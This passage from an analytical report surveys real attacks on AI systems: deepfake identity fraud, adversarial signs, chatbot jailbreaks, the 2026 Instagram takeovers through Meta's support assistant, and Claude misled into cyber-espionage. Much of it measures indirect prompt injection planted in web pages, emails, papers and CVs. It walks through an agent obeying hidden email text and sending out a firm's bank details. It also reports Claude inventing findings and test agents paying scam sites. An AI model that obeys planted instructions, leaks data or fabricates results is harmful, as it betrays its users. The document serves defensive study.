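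SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports a Spanish case in which police arrested a man who allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people in live video checks. He wanted digital certificates, which are legally recognised signatures. Police say he used face-changing software, forged documents and special lighting to imitate the documents' security features. The software failed briefly and showed his real face on camera.

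SC Media does not report how many attempts succeeded, so the Spanish case can only be counted as an attempt. But even a method that rarely works can succeed when tried that many times. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, 38 tries would give about a 54% chance of getting at least one certificate. Limiting retries and searching for one device or face behind many applications therefore add protection that a single check's error rate doesn't measure.

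### Traffic cones and steering-wheel weights

The clearest real-world case of interference with driverless cars used only traffic cones. In July 2023 a San Francisco activist group, Safe Street Rebel, began putting cones on the bonnets of robotaxis run by Cruise and Waymo. The cars stopped and generally stayed put until someone removed the cone. The group objected to the companies' plans to expand, which a state regulator was about to vote on.

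These were confirmed attacks, because the protesters used the cars for their own purpose and the companies lost the use of them. It is less clear that the software made a mistake, since stopping is a sensible response to an unexplained object on the bonnet. But any passer-by can immobilise a car that stops whenever it is unsure, and a stationary car can block traffic. Despite the protest, the California Public Utilities Commission voted in August 2023 to allow both companies to charge for rides at all hours.

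Some drivers have deceived their cars' driver-assistance systems. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot require a driver ready to take over, and Tesla's earlier versions checked this mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. Companies sold weights that imitated a driver's hand. In June 2018 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered the maker of one such device, Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it.

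Fitting such a weight is not strictly an attack on an AI system, because the car still serves its user and the weight deceives a simple force sensor. It resembles jailbreaking in that a user removes a safety rule the manufacturer imposed, but it also endangers other road users. Carmakers have since added cabin cameras to check whether the driver is watching the road. These are harder to fool with a weight, but they make the monitor itself a machine-learning system that someone could try to deceive.

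### Signs, lanes and misleading text

Researchers have gone much further than protesters or drivers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier they targeted misidentified it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The classifier was a research model and did not control a vehicle.

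Two demonstrations used commercial cars. In 2019 Tencent showed that small stickers on the road could make a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. Tesla responded that a driver could override the system at any time. In 2020 the security firm McAfee put a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera system in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph. Newer Teslas used different equipment. Neither demonstration caused a crash. Both depended on the driver not intervening, and a driverless car has nobody to intervene.

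Writing in a scene may also mislead a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, by overriding everything else in the image. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, identified an apple as an iPod after they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used printed signs to mislead models that were steering simulated cars and drones, and also a small robotic vehicle. These are laboratory results too, and they amount to indirect prompt injection through a camera. Printing and placing a sign is easy, but finding wording that works reliably may take many trials.

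### Tyres on Russian bombers

Some missiles carry a stored image of their target and, in the last part of the flight, compare it with the image from their camera. The British-French Storm Shadow, which Ukraine has fired at Russian targets, does this with an infrared camera. Changing the outline of a targeted aircraft could in principle make the comparison fail.

In September 2023 CNN published satellite images of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably there to protect against drones and that nobody knew whether they would work. Other explanations at the time included hiding the aircraft's heat and softening the blast of small explosives.

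The image-matching explanation gained support a year later, when Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion of AI that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone, a defence news site, reported that the American military had confirmed what the tyres were for. The remark is weaker evidence than that, because Moore was giving an example of how models fail on unfamiliar pictures and cited neither a test nor intelligence about Russian intentions. Central Command is also responsible for the Middle East, not Europe.

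Satellite images leave little doubt that the tyres were there, but their purpose is inferred, and no public evidence shows that they made a weapon miss. This is therefore at most a real-world attempt at deception. It may not involve machine learning, since older guidance systems use conventional software to compare images. Footage of Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025 showed drones reaching bombers with tyres on their wings, but people were steering at least some of those drones by video link, so the raid does not settle whether tyres can deceive automated guidance.

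### Why computed patterns rarely leave the laboratory

None of the confirmed cases above involved adversarial examples, which are common in the research literature. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes them as images x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the attacker's change. The attacker chooses δ to move the model's output F(x + δ) as far as possible from F(x) while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. In one of the survey's examples, a model identifies a robin with 98.23% confidence but gives the wrong answer after each pixel changes by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

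This problem is well suited to laboratory study because researchers have the model, can repeat a test exactly and can report the result as a single success rate. Few outsiders have that kind of access to a bank's face check.

Guo and colleagues list lighting, viewing angle and the limits of printing as further obstacles for a pattern on a physical object, since each can disturb a precise arrangement of colours. A δ that works for one photograph is of little use on a road sign, where the same pattern has to work from many distances as the car approaches. Even the stop-sign stickers failed in about 15% of the frames from the moving car, and a vehicle that combines evidence from several frames could correct many of the errors.

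Fooling a model may also not be enough to control the machine that uses it. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified driverless car. To stop the car, an attacker makes its vision software detect an obstacle that isn't there. A car that favours braking will stop, but one that favours keeping its speed will change lanes and drive round the obstacle, so the attacker needs to understand the planning software as well as the camera.

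Fraudsters have little reason to take on these difficulties while simple tricks work. Adversarial examples are usually meant to escape human notice, but often no human is watching when somebody takes a selfie for a bank, so a disguise can be as obvious as Jaklitsch's wig.

The frauds have become more technical in another way. The Shanghai group animated still photographs, whereas the suspect in Spain allegedly changed his face during a live video call. Face-swapping software needs a lot of computation, but its user doesn't need to understand the mathematics or have a copy of the bank's model. A face swap is also meant to look like the victim to both people and machines, while an adversarial pattern exploits a difference in how they process images. Better face swaps therefore don't show that criminals are taking up adversarial patterns.

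That could change where products rely on models that anyone can download, because an attacker can then study an exact copy. Armed forces also have more reason than fraudsters to fund the work. In 2020 researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute that does defence research, used altered aerial images to test whether computed patches could hide aircraft from automatic detection from above. No military use has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that nobody has tried such patches. A missed target looks much the same whether a pattern, poor weather or an ordinary error caused it, and a force whose patches worked would want to keep them secret.

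## Talking chatbots and support assistants out of their rules

An attacker may be able to talk a company's support chatbot out of its rules just by typing a message, which is called direct prompt injection. Fooling a bank's face check, by comparison, requires forged images and often special software. The harm from a chatbot attack depends mostly on what the company has allowed the model to do.

### Why a model's rules are open to argument

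A company that sets up a chatbot gives the model written instructions, such as to discuss only deliveries and never to promise a refund above $50. When a customer writes in, software joins these instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one sequence of text, with markers that show who wrote each part. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each word (or piece of a word) is to come next. It adds one of these words or pieces to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

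Nothing in that calculation makes the model follow the company's rules over a customer's conflicting request, so developers have to train it to do so. They give it many conversations in which customers ask for things the company forbids, and reward the replies that keep to the rules. OpenAI's researchers described a scheme of this kind, which they called an "instruction hierarchy", in 2024. Such training makes rule-breaking replies much less likely, but the customer's words are still part of the input, and different wording can still change the result. Instructions planted in a web page or email that the model reads exploit the same weakness. As with spam filters, an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it.

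A refund limit in ordinary code is much firmer, because the program rejects any request above 50, whatever reason the customer gives. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with fixed rules, but those rules do not work for language models. Companies also want language models to be somewhat flexible, because they use them to handle unforeseen requests.

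### From embarrassing replies to real transactions

In December 2023 visitors to a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT and would do much more than discuss cars. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell a large SUV for one dollar and to describe the offer as legally binding. The dealer took the chatbot down and did not sell the car at that price. A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a British customer of the delivery company DPD, tried to trace a missing parcel through its chatbot. When that failed, Beauchamp got the chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

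These were confirmed attacks, since both customers deliberately broke the chatbots' rules, but they were also jokes. The chatbots could only produce text, and a court probably wouldn't enforce a one-dollar sale when the buyer knew that the dealer had never meant to offer it. Companies are sometimes held responsible for what their chatbots write, though. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger who had relied in good faith on its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares.

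Manipulating a chatbot can do more harm once a company connects the model to money or accounts. According to an AI Incident Database entry, a user induced a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. If the entry is accurate, the loss was immediate, and no court had to decide whether the bot's words were binding. Control of a customer's account can be worth as much to a thief, and by 2026 some support assistants could change passwords.

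### What Meta's assistant was allowed to do

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced the worldwide launch of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. It typically responded in under five seconds, and besides answering questions it could report scams, change privacy and profile settings, and reset passwords. Meta's product page also listed changing contact information and helping users regain access to an account. At launch most of these actions worked only on Facebook, with Instagram to follow, but Meta had already begun to offer the assistant to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram.

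Customers who can't log in are the hardest to help safely, because they can't prove who they are with a password, and some have also lost access to the email address or phone number on file. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, quotes another blog's complaint that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Many of these customers would have welcomed a faster service.

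Meta also presented AI as protection against account theft. Its March announcement described an early test in which an AI system stopped a takeover by connecting three events that each looked harmless alone: a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

### The Instagram takeovers of April and May 2026

Attackers found they could get the assistant to email them password-reset links for other people's Instagram accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that the breach began on 17 April and that Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later. It may have started earlier. The Decoder cites a claim by the security blog The CyberSec Guru that the method first came up in Telegram channels in late March.

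The abuse attracted little public attention until the last weekend of May, when instructions spread on Telegram and attackers took over several well-known accounts. Krebs on Security reported that pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also lists the cosmetics retailer Sephora among the victims, and NDTV's *Hackers Trick Meta's AI To Infiltrate Instagram Accounts* includes the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong.

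Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers claimed the names they had taken were worth more than $500,000, while The Decoder cites a reported value of over $1 million for just two names. These figures are asking prices or guesses, so they are weak evidence of what the thieves earned.

Accounts differ on when Meta fixed the problem and whether the fix worked. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to the evening of Friday 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the breach. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said on Monday that the company had already fixed the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* notes that more users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, and that people in the same Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only noticed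 later. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human at Meta.

Meta disabled the recovery tool, cancelled the reset links the flaw had produced and reset the passwords of affected accounts. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers could have obtained phone numbers, dates of birth and direct messages, but Meta did not know whether they had looked at any of this information.

### Why 20,225 is an upper bound

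Meta's notice to the Maine authorities lists 20,225 people as affected, 30 of them in Maine. In a parallel letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its count an upper bound. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security), the first report on the notice, reversed that meaning by putting the number at "at least 20,225".

The count covers people without two-factor authentication whose password had changed through the support tool and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some may have been rightful owners who used the tool as intended. An owner who writes in from a new email address can leave much the same traces as a thief, which is presumably why Meta could not tell the two apart.

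Meta has given no lower bound, so the notice supports only "up to about 20,000". That upper bound relies on Meta's start date of 17 April. If the claim about late March is right and thefts began earlier, the true total could be higher.

### The protection from two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, so resetting a password was not enough to get in. Meta's notice and the hackers both contradict The Decoder's report that the attackers bypassed this protection entirely during the takeovers. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method had failed against every account with a second factor. The site added that even codes sent by text message, the weakest option on Instagram, would probably have stopped them.

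The figure of 20,225 is not evidence for this, because Meta excluded accounts with two-factor authentication from it. The hackers' statement is more persuasive, because they admitted a limit that matches Meta's description even though they had an incentive to exaggerate what their method could do.

### Persuasion or a missing check

Commentators disagreed about what had gone wrong. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI chatbots can be persuaded and tricked in the same way as human support staff. The Decoder called the takeovers prompt injection and blamed the model's inability to reliably tell an innocent request from a malicious one.

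In the letter quoted by SecurityWeek, Meta said the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a separate piece of ordinary software that should have compared the email address supplied in the chat with the one on the account. According to the company, this check failed, and the system sent the reset link to the stranger's address instead of rejecting the request.

The published evidence fits Meta's explanation better. The attackers made a plain request, and nothing public shows that Meta had told the assistant to refuse such requests. Willison (2026), the software developer who named prompt injection, thought the case hardly counted as an example of it. The same mistake can happen without a chatbot. In January 2024 GitLab, which programmers use to store and share code, fixed a flaw that let its normal password-reset function send emails to unverified addresses.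 Two-factor authentication prevented full takeovers there too.

Meta's explanation leaves out its decision to let a chatbot start password resets for people who had not logged in. With that design, a single missing comparison was enough to let an attacker take over an account. Willison objected to letting a support bot skip through the entire recovery process. Meta was also promoting AI support across its apps at the time, so it had an interest in attributing the breach to a routine bug.

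If the assistant passes on a thief's request with probability *a*, and the software behind it then accepts the request with probability *b*, the thief gets a reset link with probability *ab*. Meta's bug made *b* close to 1, so even if better training had cut *a* to 0.01, about 100 of every 10,000 attempts would still have succeeded. A working address check would have made *b* zero, and every attempt would have failed, however easily the assistant could be persuaded.

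Under either explanation, the takeovers are a confirmed attack on a deployed AI system, because such a system includes the software and permissions around the model. It is much more doubtful that they were also direct prompt injection.

### Preventing another takeover

If persuasion was the main cause, Meta needs better-trained models, stricter instructions and filters that flag suspicious conversations. These measures reduce the number of successful attacks but cannot guarantee that every attack will fail. If the missing check was the main cause, Meta can fix it with conventional engineering, by putting the check in code that the model cannot override and testing that code as carefully as its login page. Meta said it would restore the tool only after repairing the address check, and that it was examining its other recovery systems.

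The second remedy is worth having even if the first explanation is correct. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original email address or to a device the owner has already verified. But recovery tools exist partly for people who have lost access to both, and a strict check would shut them out along with the thieves.

A company could pass these cases to human staff, although people can be persuaded too. It could also impose a waiting period of a few days and warn the original address. The delay would annoy a rightful owner but give a victim time to object. It would also make quick resale harder. The Decoder reports that some of the stolen usernames changed hands within minutes.

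Least privilege would also have limited the damage. An assistant can explain how recovery works and open a request without having the authority to complete it. This restriction would have made the assistant somewhat less convenient than Meta had advertised, since it was supposed to resolve problems from start to finish.

### Models misled into helping with break-ins

Companies can write hard checks for a support assistant because they know which of its actions are dangerous. This is harder with general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude, which customers use for many kinds of work, including legitimate security tests. A request to find weaknesses in a network could come from the network's owner or from an intruder, and its wording may not show which.

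In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used false pretexts to get Claude's help. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

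Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the step from exploring a network to breaking in, and decided what to take. At the busiest times, Claude performed several operations a second, far faster than a human team could. But it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

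The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* describes critics' complaints that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search for the same intruders. After a US senator expressed alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour their own company, were manipulating the senator. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* cites experts who thought Anthropic had played down the human contribution, and some who suspected a marketing motive.

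The missing traces are the most serious of these problems, because outsiders could not check the intrusions without them. The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret because the campaign depends on choosing a victim, which takes far less work than scanning thousands of servers. Marketing is a less convincing explanation, since customers also learned from the report that spies had got past Claude's safety training.

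Later cases make the general claim more believable, but they don't confirm the details of that campaign. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* describes research by the Israeli startup Gambit Security on an unknown hacker who used both chatbots against Mexican government networks for about a month from December 2025. The hacker took as much as 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. *Vibe Hacking*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports two further campaigns against Latin American governments and financial organisations, in which AI agents worked on every stage from first entry to data theft.

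*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then the method of the 2025 campaign had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. People still set the targets and reviewed what the AI agents had stolen.

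Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such misuse is. A separate Anthropic study drew on 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. That study is a better guide to the volume of abuse on Anthropic's service, but a ban does not prove that a break-in occurred, and one person may have held several accounts.

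### The 400 Latin American targets

The largest claim so far dates from 21 October 2026. *CARLIY0S*, a report by Straiker, which sells security software for AI agents, describes attacks on more than 400 Latin American banks and other financial institutions. It attributes them to CyberCartel, a criminal group whose members have targeted the region's financial sector for more than a decade. The group had built a system that gave different jobs to Claude, xAI's Grok and Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Straiker says it gained access to the group's working environment, including a database of stolen material with 4,493 records.

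The figure of over 400 institutions in Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* is best read as the number attacked. According to the headline, the group stole passwords and details from all of them, but the database does not establish that. It averages about 11 records per target, and Straiker's inventory lists 2,911 email addresses, which attackers can often collect without breaking into a bank. The inventory also lists 903 account numbers and 43 credentials connected with payment infrastructure, and a few of those credentials could do more damage than all the addresses. Tom's Hardware also reports that the criminals got into individual customers' bank accounts. The theft of some data is therefore fairly well supported.

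The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* and the Tom's Hardware article both rely on Straiker's investigation, so the three accounts amount to one piece of evidence. Straiker benefits commercially when companies worry about AI-driven attacks, but it worked from the criminals' own files, which are more direct evidence than most security firms get. So far, nobody seems to have independently confirmed its figures, and few seem to have publicly challenged them.

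The 400 targets also don't measure how often the models' safety rules failed, because a criminal who gets a model to help once can use that help against many banks. CyberCartel uses several suppliers, which makes the usual remedy of banning accounts less effective. If Anthropic bans the group, the group can move its work to Grok or Kimi. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi models, so criminals can run copies on their own computers with no account to ban. A provider can ask for proof of identity before it allows sensitive security work, which puts the check outside the conversation, as with Instagram's email addresses. This only works for models that people have to reach through the provider.

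## Instructions hidden in web pages, emails and documents

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and an innocent user sets them off with an ordinary request. Unlike the intruders who misled Claude, the attacker doesn't have to talk to the AI. Researchers have repeatedly made commercial assistants leak private data this way. People have also planted thousands of such instructions on the public web, mostly as jokes, advertising or attempts to keep AI companies away. There is hardly any evidence that anyone has lost money or data to them.

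### One injection from start to finish

Suppose the manager of a small firm has an agent that reads her email, searches the firm's shared files and sends messages for her. An outsider sends her an email that looks like an enquiry from a supplier but contains hidden text that instructs AI systems to find the firm's bank details and send them to an outside address. Nothing happens until the next morning, when she asks the agent to summarise her unread mail. The agent fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input, which already includes the developer's instructions and her request.

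Training is supposed to make the model treat fetched material as information, not as orders, but it sometimes fails, as it does with a support chatbot's rules. If it fails here, the model treats the passage as part of its task. The agent searches the files, sends the bank details and then writes the summary she asked for. She may never learn that anything else happened, because the firm's records show only an authorised agent using its own access.

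The attack can fail at several points. A spam filter may stop the email, the software may remove the invisible passage, or the model may recognise the instructions and ignore them. Even a model that obeys can do only what the agent's permissions allow. The most dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to strangers' content and a way to send information out, which security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". An agent without all three can still do harm. One that can only write summaries can mislead its user, and one with a payment card can lose money even if it sees no private data.

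### EchoLeak and later demonstrations

In June 2025 the Israeli firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email, files and chats. An outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email, and the employee did not need to open it or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and pass some of that material to the outsider. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

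EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known victims, though headlines don't always make that clear. Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot*, for example, pairs it with the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which spies broke into real organisations.

Researchers have since found many similar flaws. The independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025, and by the middle of the month had covered ten AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack that leaked support tickets and internal documents from Rovo, an agent made by the software company Atlassian. The attack needed no click from the victim and worked even where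 the organisation had restricted Rovo's web searches.

In August 2026 Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the firm Adversa, showed that a web page could make xAI's assistant Grok leak a user's chats and personal information when the user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions were encrypted, so filters that scan incoming text did not recognise them, but Grok could decode them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok was still leaking data two months after xAI learned of the flaw. In the same week, another researcher's attack got a password out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, 14 months after the disclosure of EchoLeak, so repairing that earlier flaw had evidently not closed other routes.

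None of these demonstrations shows how often an attack would work, because researchers publish their successes and seldom report how many attempts failed first.

### Counting planted instructions on the web

Real attempts are easiest to find on the public web, which anyone can search. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many of the matches came from tutorials and news articles about the subject. After a partly manual check, the researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

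Two other search services, which scan internet-connected machines directly, brought the total to 15,387. More than half of these (8,469) were meant to make an AI system produce nonsense, such as strings of random numbers. Another 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tested whether a visitor was a machine. About 1,500 promoted a product, website or person. Only 13 asked for confidential data, and nine of those asked just for the model's own operating instructions.

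It is debatable whether the attempts to produce rubbish are offensive, as Khodayari and colleagues classify them. In the Common Crawl sample, website operators had placed about four-fifths of the instructions on their own pages. An operator who feeds nonsense to the programs that copy a site for AI training may well consider this self-defence. Visitors' comments and other contributions contained under 2% of the instructions, so there is little sign of outsiders planting them on other people's sites.

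About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and many of the rest were in text too small or too faint to see. A legitimate operator might hide a message to machines because people have no use for it, so invisibility alone doesn't prove bad intent.

Google published the results of its own search in April 2026. It also used Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first looked for well-known phrases, then Google's model Gemini judged whether each passage was out of place on its page, and finally people reviewed the results. Google found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a smaller number of malicious instructions. Some of the malicious instructions were meant to make an agent delete its user's files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing,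 but Sophistication Still Low* adds that others told the AI system to collect passwords and email them to an address.

Most of these hidden instructions were crude. Google's published example of attempted data theft was a website author's experiment, and the company saw few signs that attackers had adopted the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. But it found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

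That percentage has received more attention than it warrants. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the 32% rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also didn't say whether it had adjusted for monthly changes in the archive's size, and it published only one comparison although it had scanned several editions. The figure is decent evidence that interest was growing, but it doesn't support a forecast.

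Planted instructions as a whole are less new than the 32% might suggest. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% had already contained planted instructions then. (This method misses pages whose owners had removed the instructions before October 2025, so it can't give a growth rate either.)

Both searches have large gaps. They relied on known phrases, mostly in English, and Common Crawl does not include most social media or anything behind a login. A careful attacker could also show the instructions only to AI agents and send the archive's software a harmless page. The counts are therefore minimums for the open web. Neither search covered email, where EchoLeak would have happened.

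### The scam advert and the ten pages

Security firms have looked for more harmful examples. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases and listed 22 techniques used to write or hide the instructions. Apart from those cases, it described a more worrying page, which advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its makers had hidden 24 passages in it, all intended to get an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the scam.

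An attack on an AI ad reviewer could do more harm than an attack on one person's assistant, because one wrong approval can put a scam in front of many people. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against an ad-checking system in real use, and it did not document a victim in any of the 12 numbered cases. The advert is an attempt seen in the wild, and the most clearly criminal one that Unit 42 described.

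The other cases vary much more than their labels suggest. Unit 42 could rarely tell whether an instruction had worked, so it graded each one by the harm its author apparently intended. A hidden comment telling an AI agent to delete its database is rated "critical" even if no agent with a database was likely to visit the page. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 did not publish the total behind these percentages.

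In April 2026 the security firm Forcepoint described another ten pages. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani presents them as proof that attackers are actively using the technique and writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the article doesn't show this happening in any of them. One page, which had instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also one of Unit 42's 12 cases, so adding the two collections would count it twice.

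Several of the ten look like jokes or games. One contained a request for a poem about corn, another was meant to fill summaries with the word "cows", and a third was labelled "AI funnies" by its author. The page that Sewani describes as an attempt to steal a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual word for the prize in a hacking competition.

Sewani argues that the same wording on several sites points to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions in their collection, including the pranks and copyright notices, which raises the simpler possibility that people copy popular phrases from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

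### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they had found would work. They chose 100, gave the page containing each one to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or about 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of their trials, and commercial models whose weights are not public did so in five of 800, or 0.6%.

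Models followed hidden instructions 3.9% of the time when software had reduced the page to plain text, because hidden passages then looked the same as the rest of the article. The rate fell to 0.2% when the models received the website's complete original response. Some of that drop occurred because the longer input was too much for some models, which produced no usable answer. In six trials, a model followed a malicious instruction even though its output identified the instruction as malicious.

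The low average of 0.6% is only partly reassuring, because most of the 100 instructions were written by amateurs who had probably never tested them. A serious attacker can try many versions on a copy of the target model and use only the best, so the average is not typical of skilled attackers. In a Forcepoint laboratory trial, which Gibney reports in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, a hidden passage written by the company's staff hijacked an email summariser in 100% of runs. That summariser had none of the protection a careful company would add, so this result is not typical of products in use.

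The security company Zscaler tested AI agents against a real scam it had found online. The scam site posed as documentation for programming software and claimed that a $3 licence would clear an error. Hidden text repeated the claim for any AI agent that came looking for help. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 models. According to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the agent paid when running on four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini.

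The scam site is real, but the payments were made in a laboratory test by Zscaler's own agent, with imaginary money and no spending limit. The company still describes this as "measurable real-world impact". The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received some money, though SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small sum the site requested. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent made it, because the site also displayed its payment buttons to human programmers.

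Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that the scammers chose amounts of $1 to $5 to stay below fraud-alert thresholds and agents' typical spending limits. His explanation is plausible, and such small losses would also be hard to find because few people investigate a missing $3.

In a second campaign, scammers imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid text that described their copy as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the copy as genuine when they were also given the real site. One model accepted it when it was included among other web sources, and a different model did when it was given only the copy. Even an agent that cannot make payments can therefore lead to a loss, because a user who relies on its answer could connect a wallet to the fraudulent site.

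### Hidden text in papers and job applications

Many people who try indirect prompt injection are not criminals. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers, posted online before peer review, that contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States.

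The authors disagreed about whether this was wrong. A KAIST professor called it inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. A Waseda professor defended it as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who break the rules by handing their work to AI. That defence is weak because the instructions asked for praise, when an instruction to mention a harmless, odd word would have worked just as well as a trap.

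KAIST said it would not tolerate the practice and would draw up guidelines. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest, declared that hiding text to obtain a good review is scientific misconduct, even though it also barred reviewers from using AI to write their reviews. For its 2026 meeting, the conference itself hid harmless instructions in the papers it sent out, used them to identify reviewers who had broken a promise not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers.

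Some job applicants also hide instructions to promote themselves. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions promoting a candidate, on 40 pages across 23 websites. That count is a poor guide to the total because most applicants send their CVs directly to employers rather than posting them publicly. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, which makes recruitment software, put the share at about 1%.

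The difference between 10% and 1% may come from what each company counted. Long before language models existed, applicants hid keywords in CVs to get past simpler software that searched for them. Neither company's figure separates hidden keywords, which are deceptive but aren't instructions, from hidden instructions. The figures also don't show how many applicants got an interview because of the hidden text. Some recruiters reject anyone they catch, which makes the trick risky for a candidate who was already qualified.

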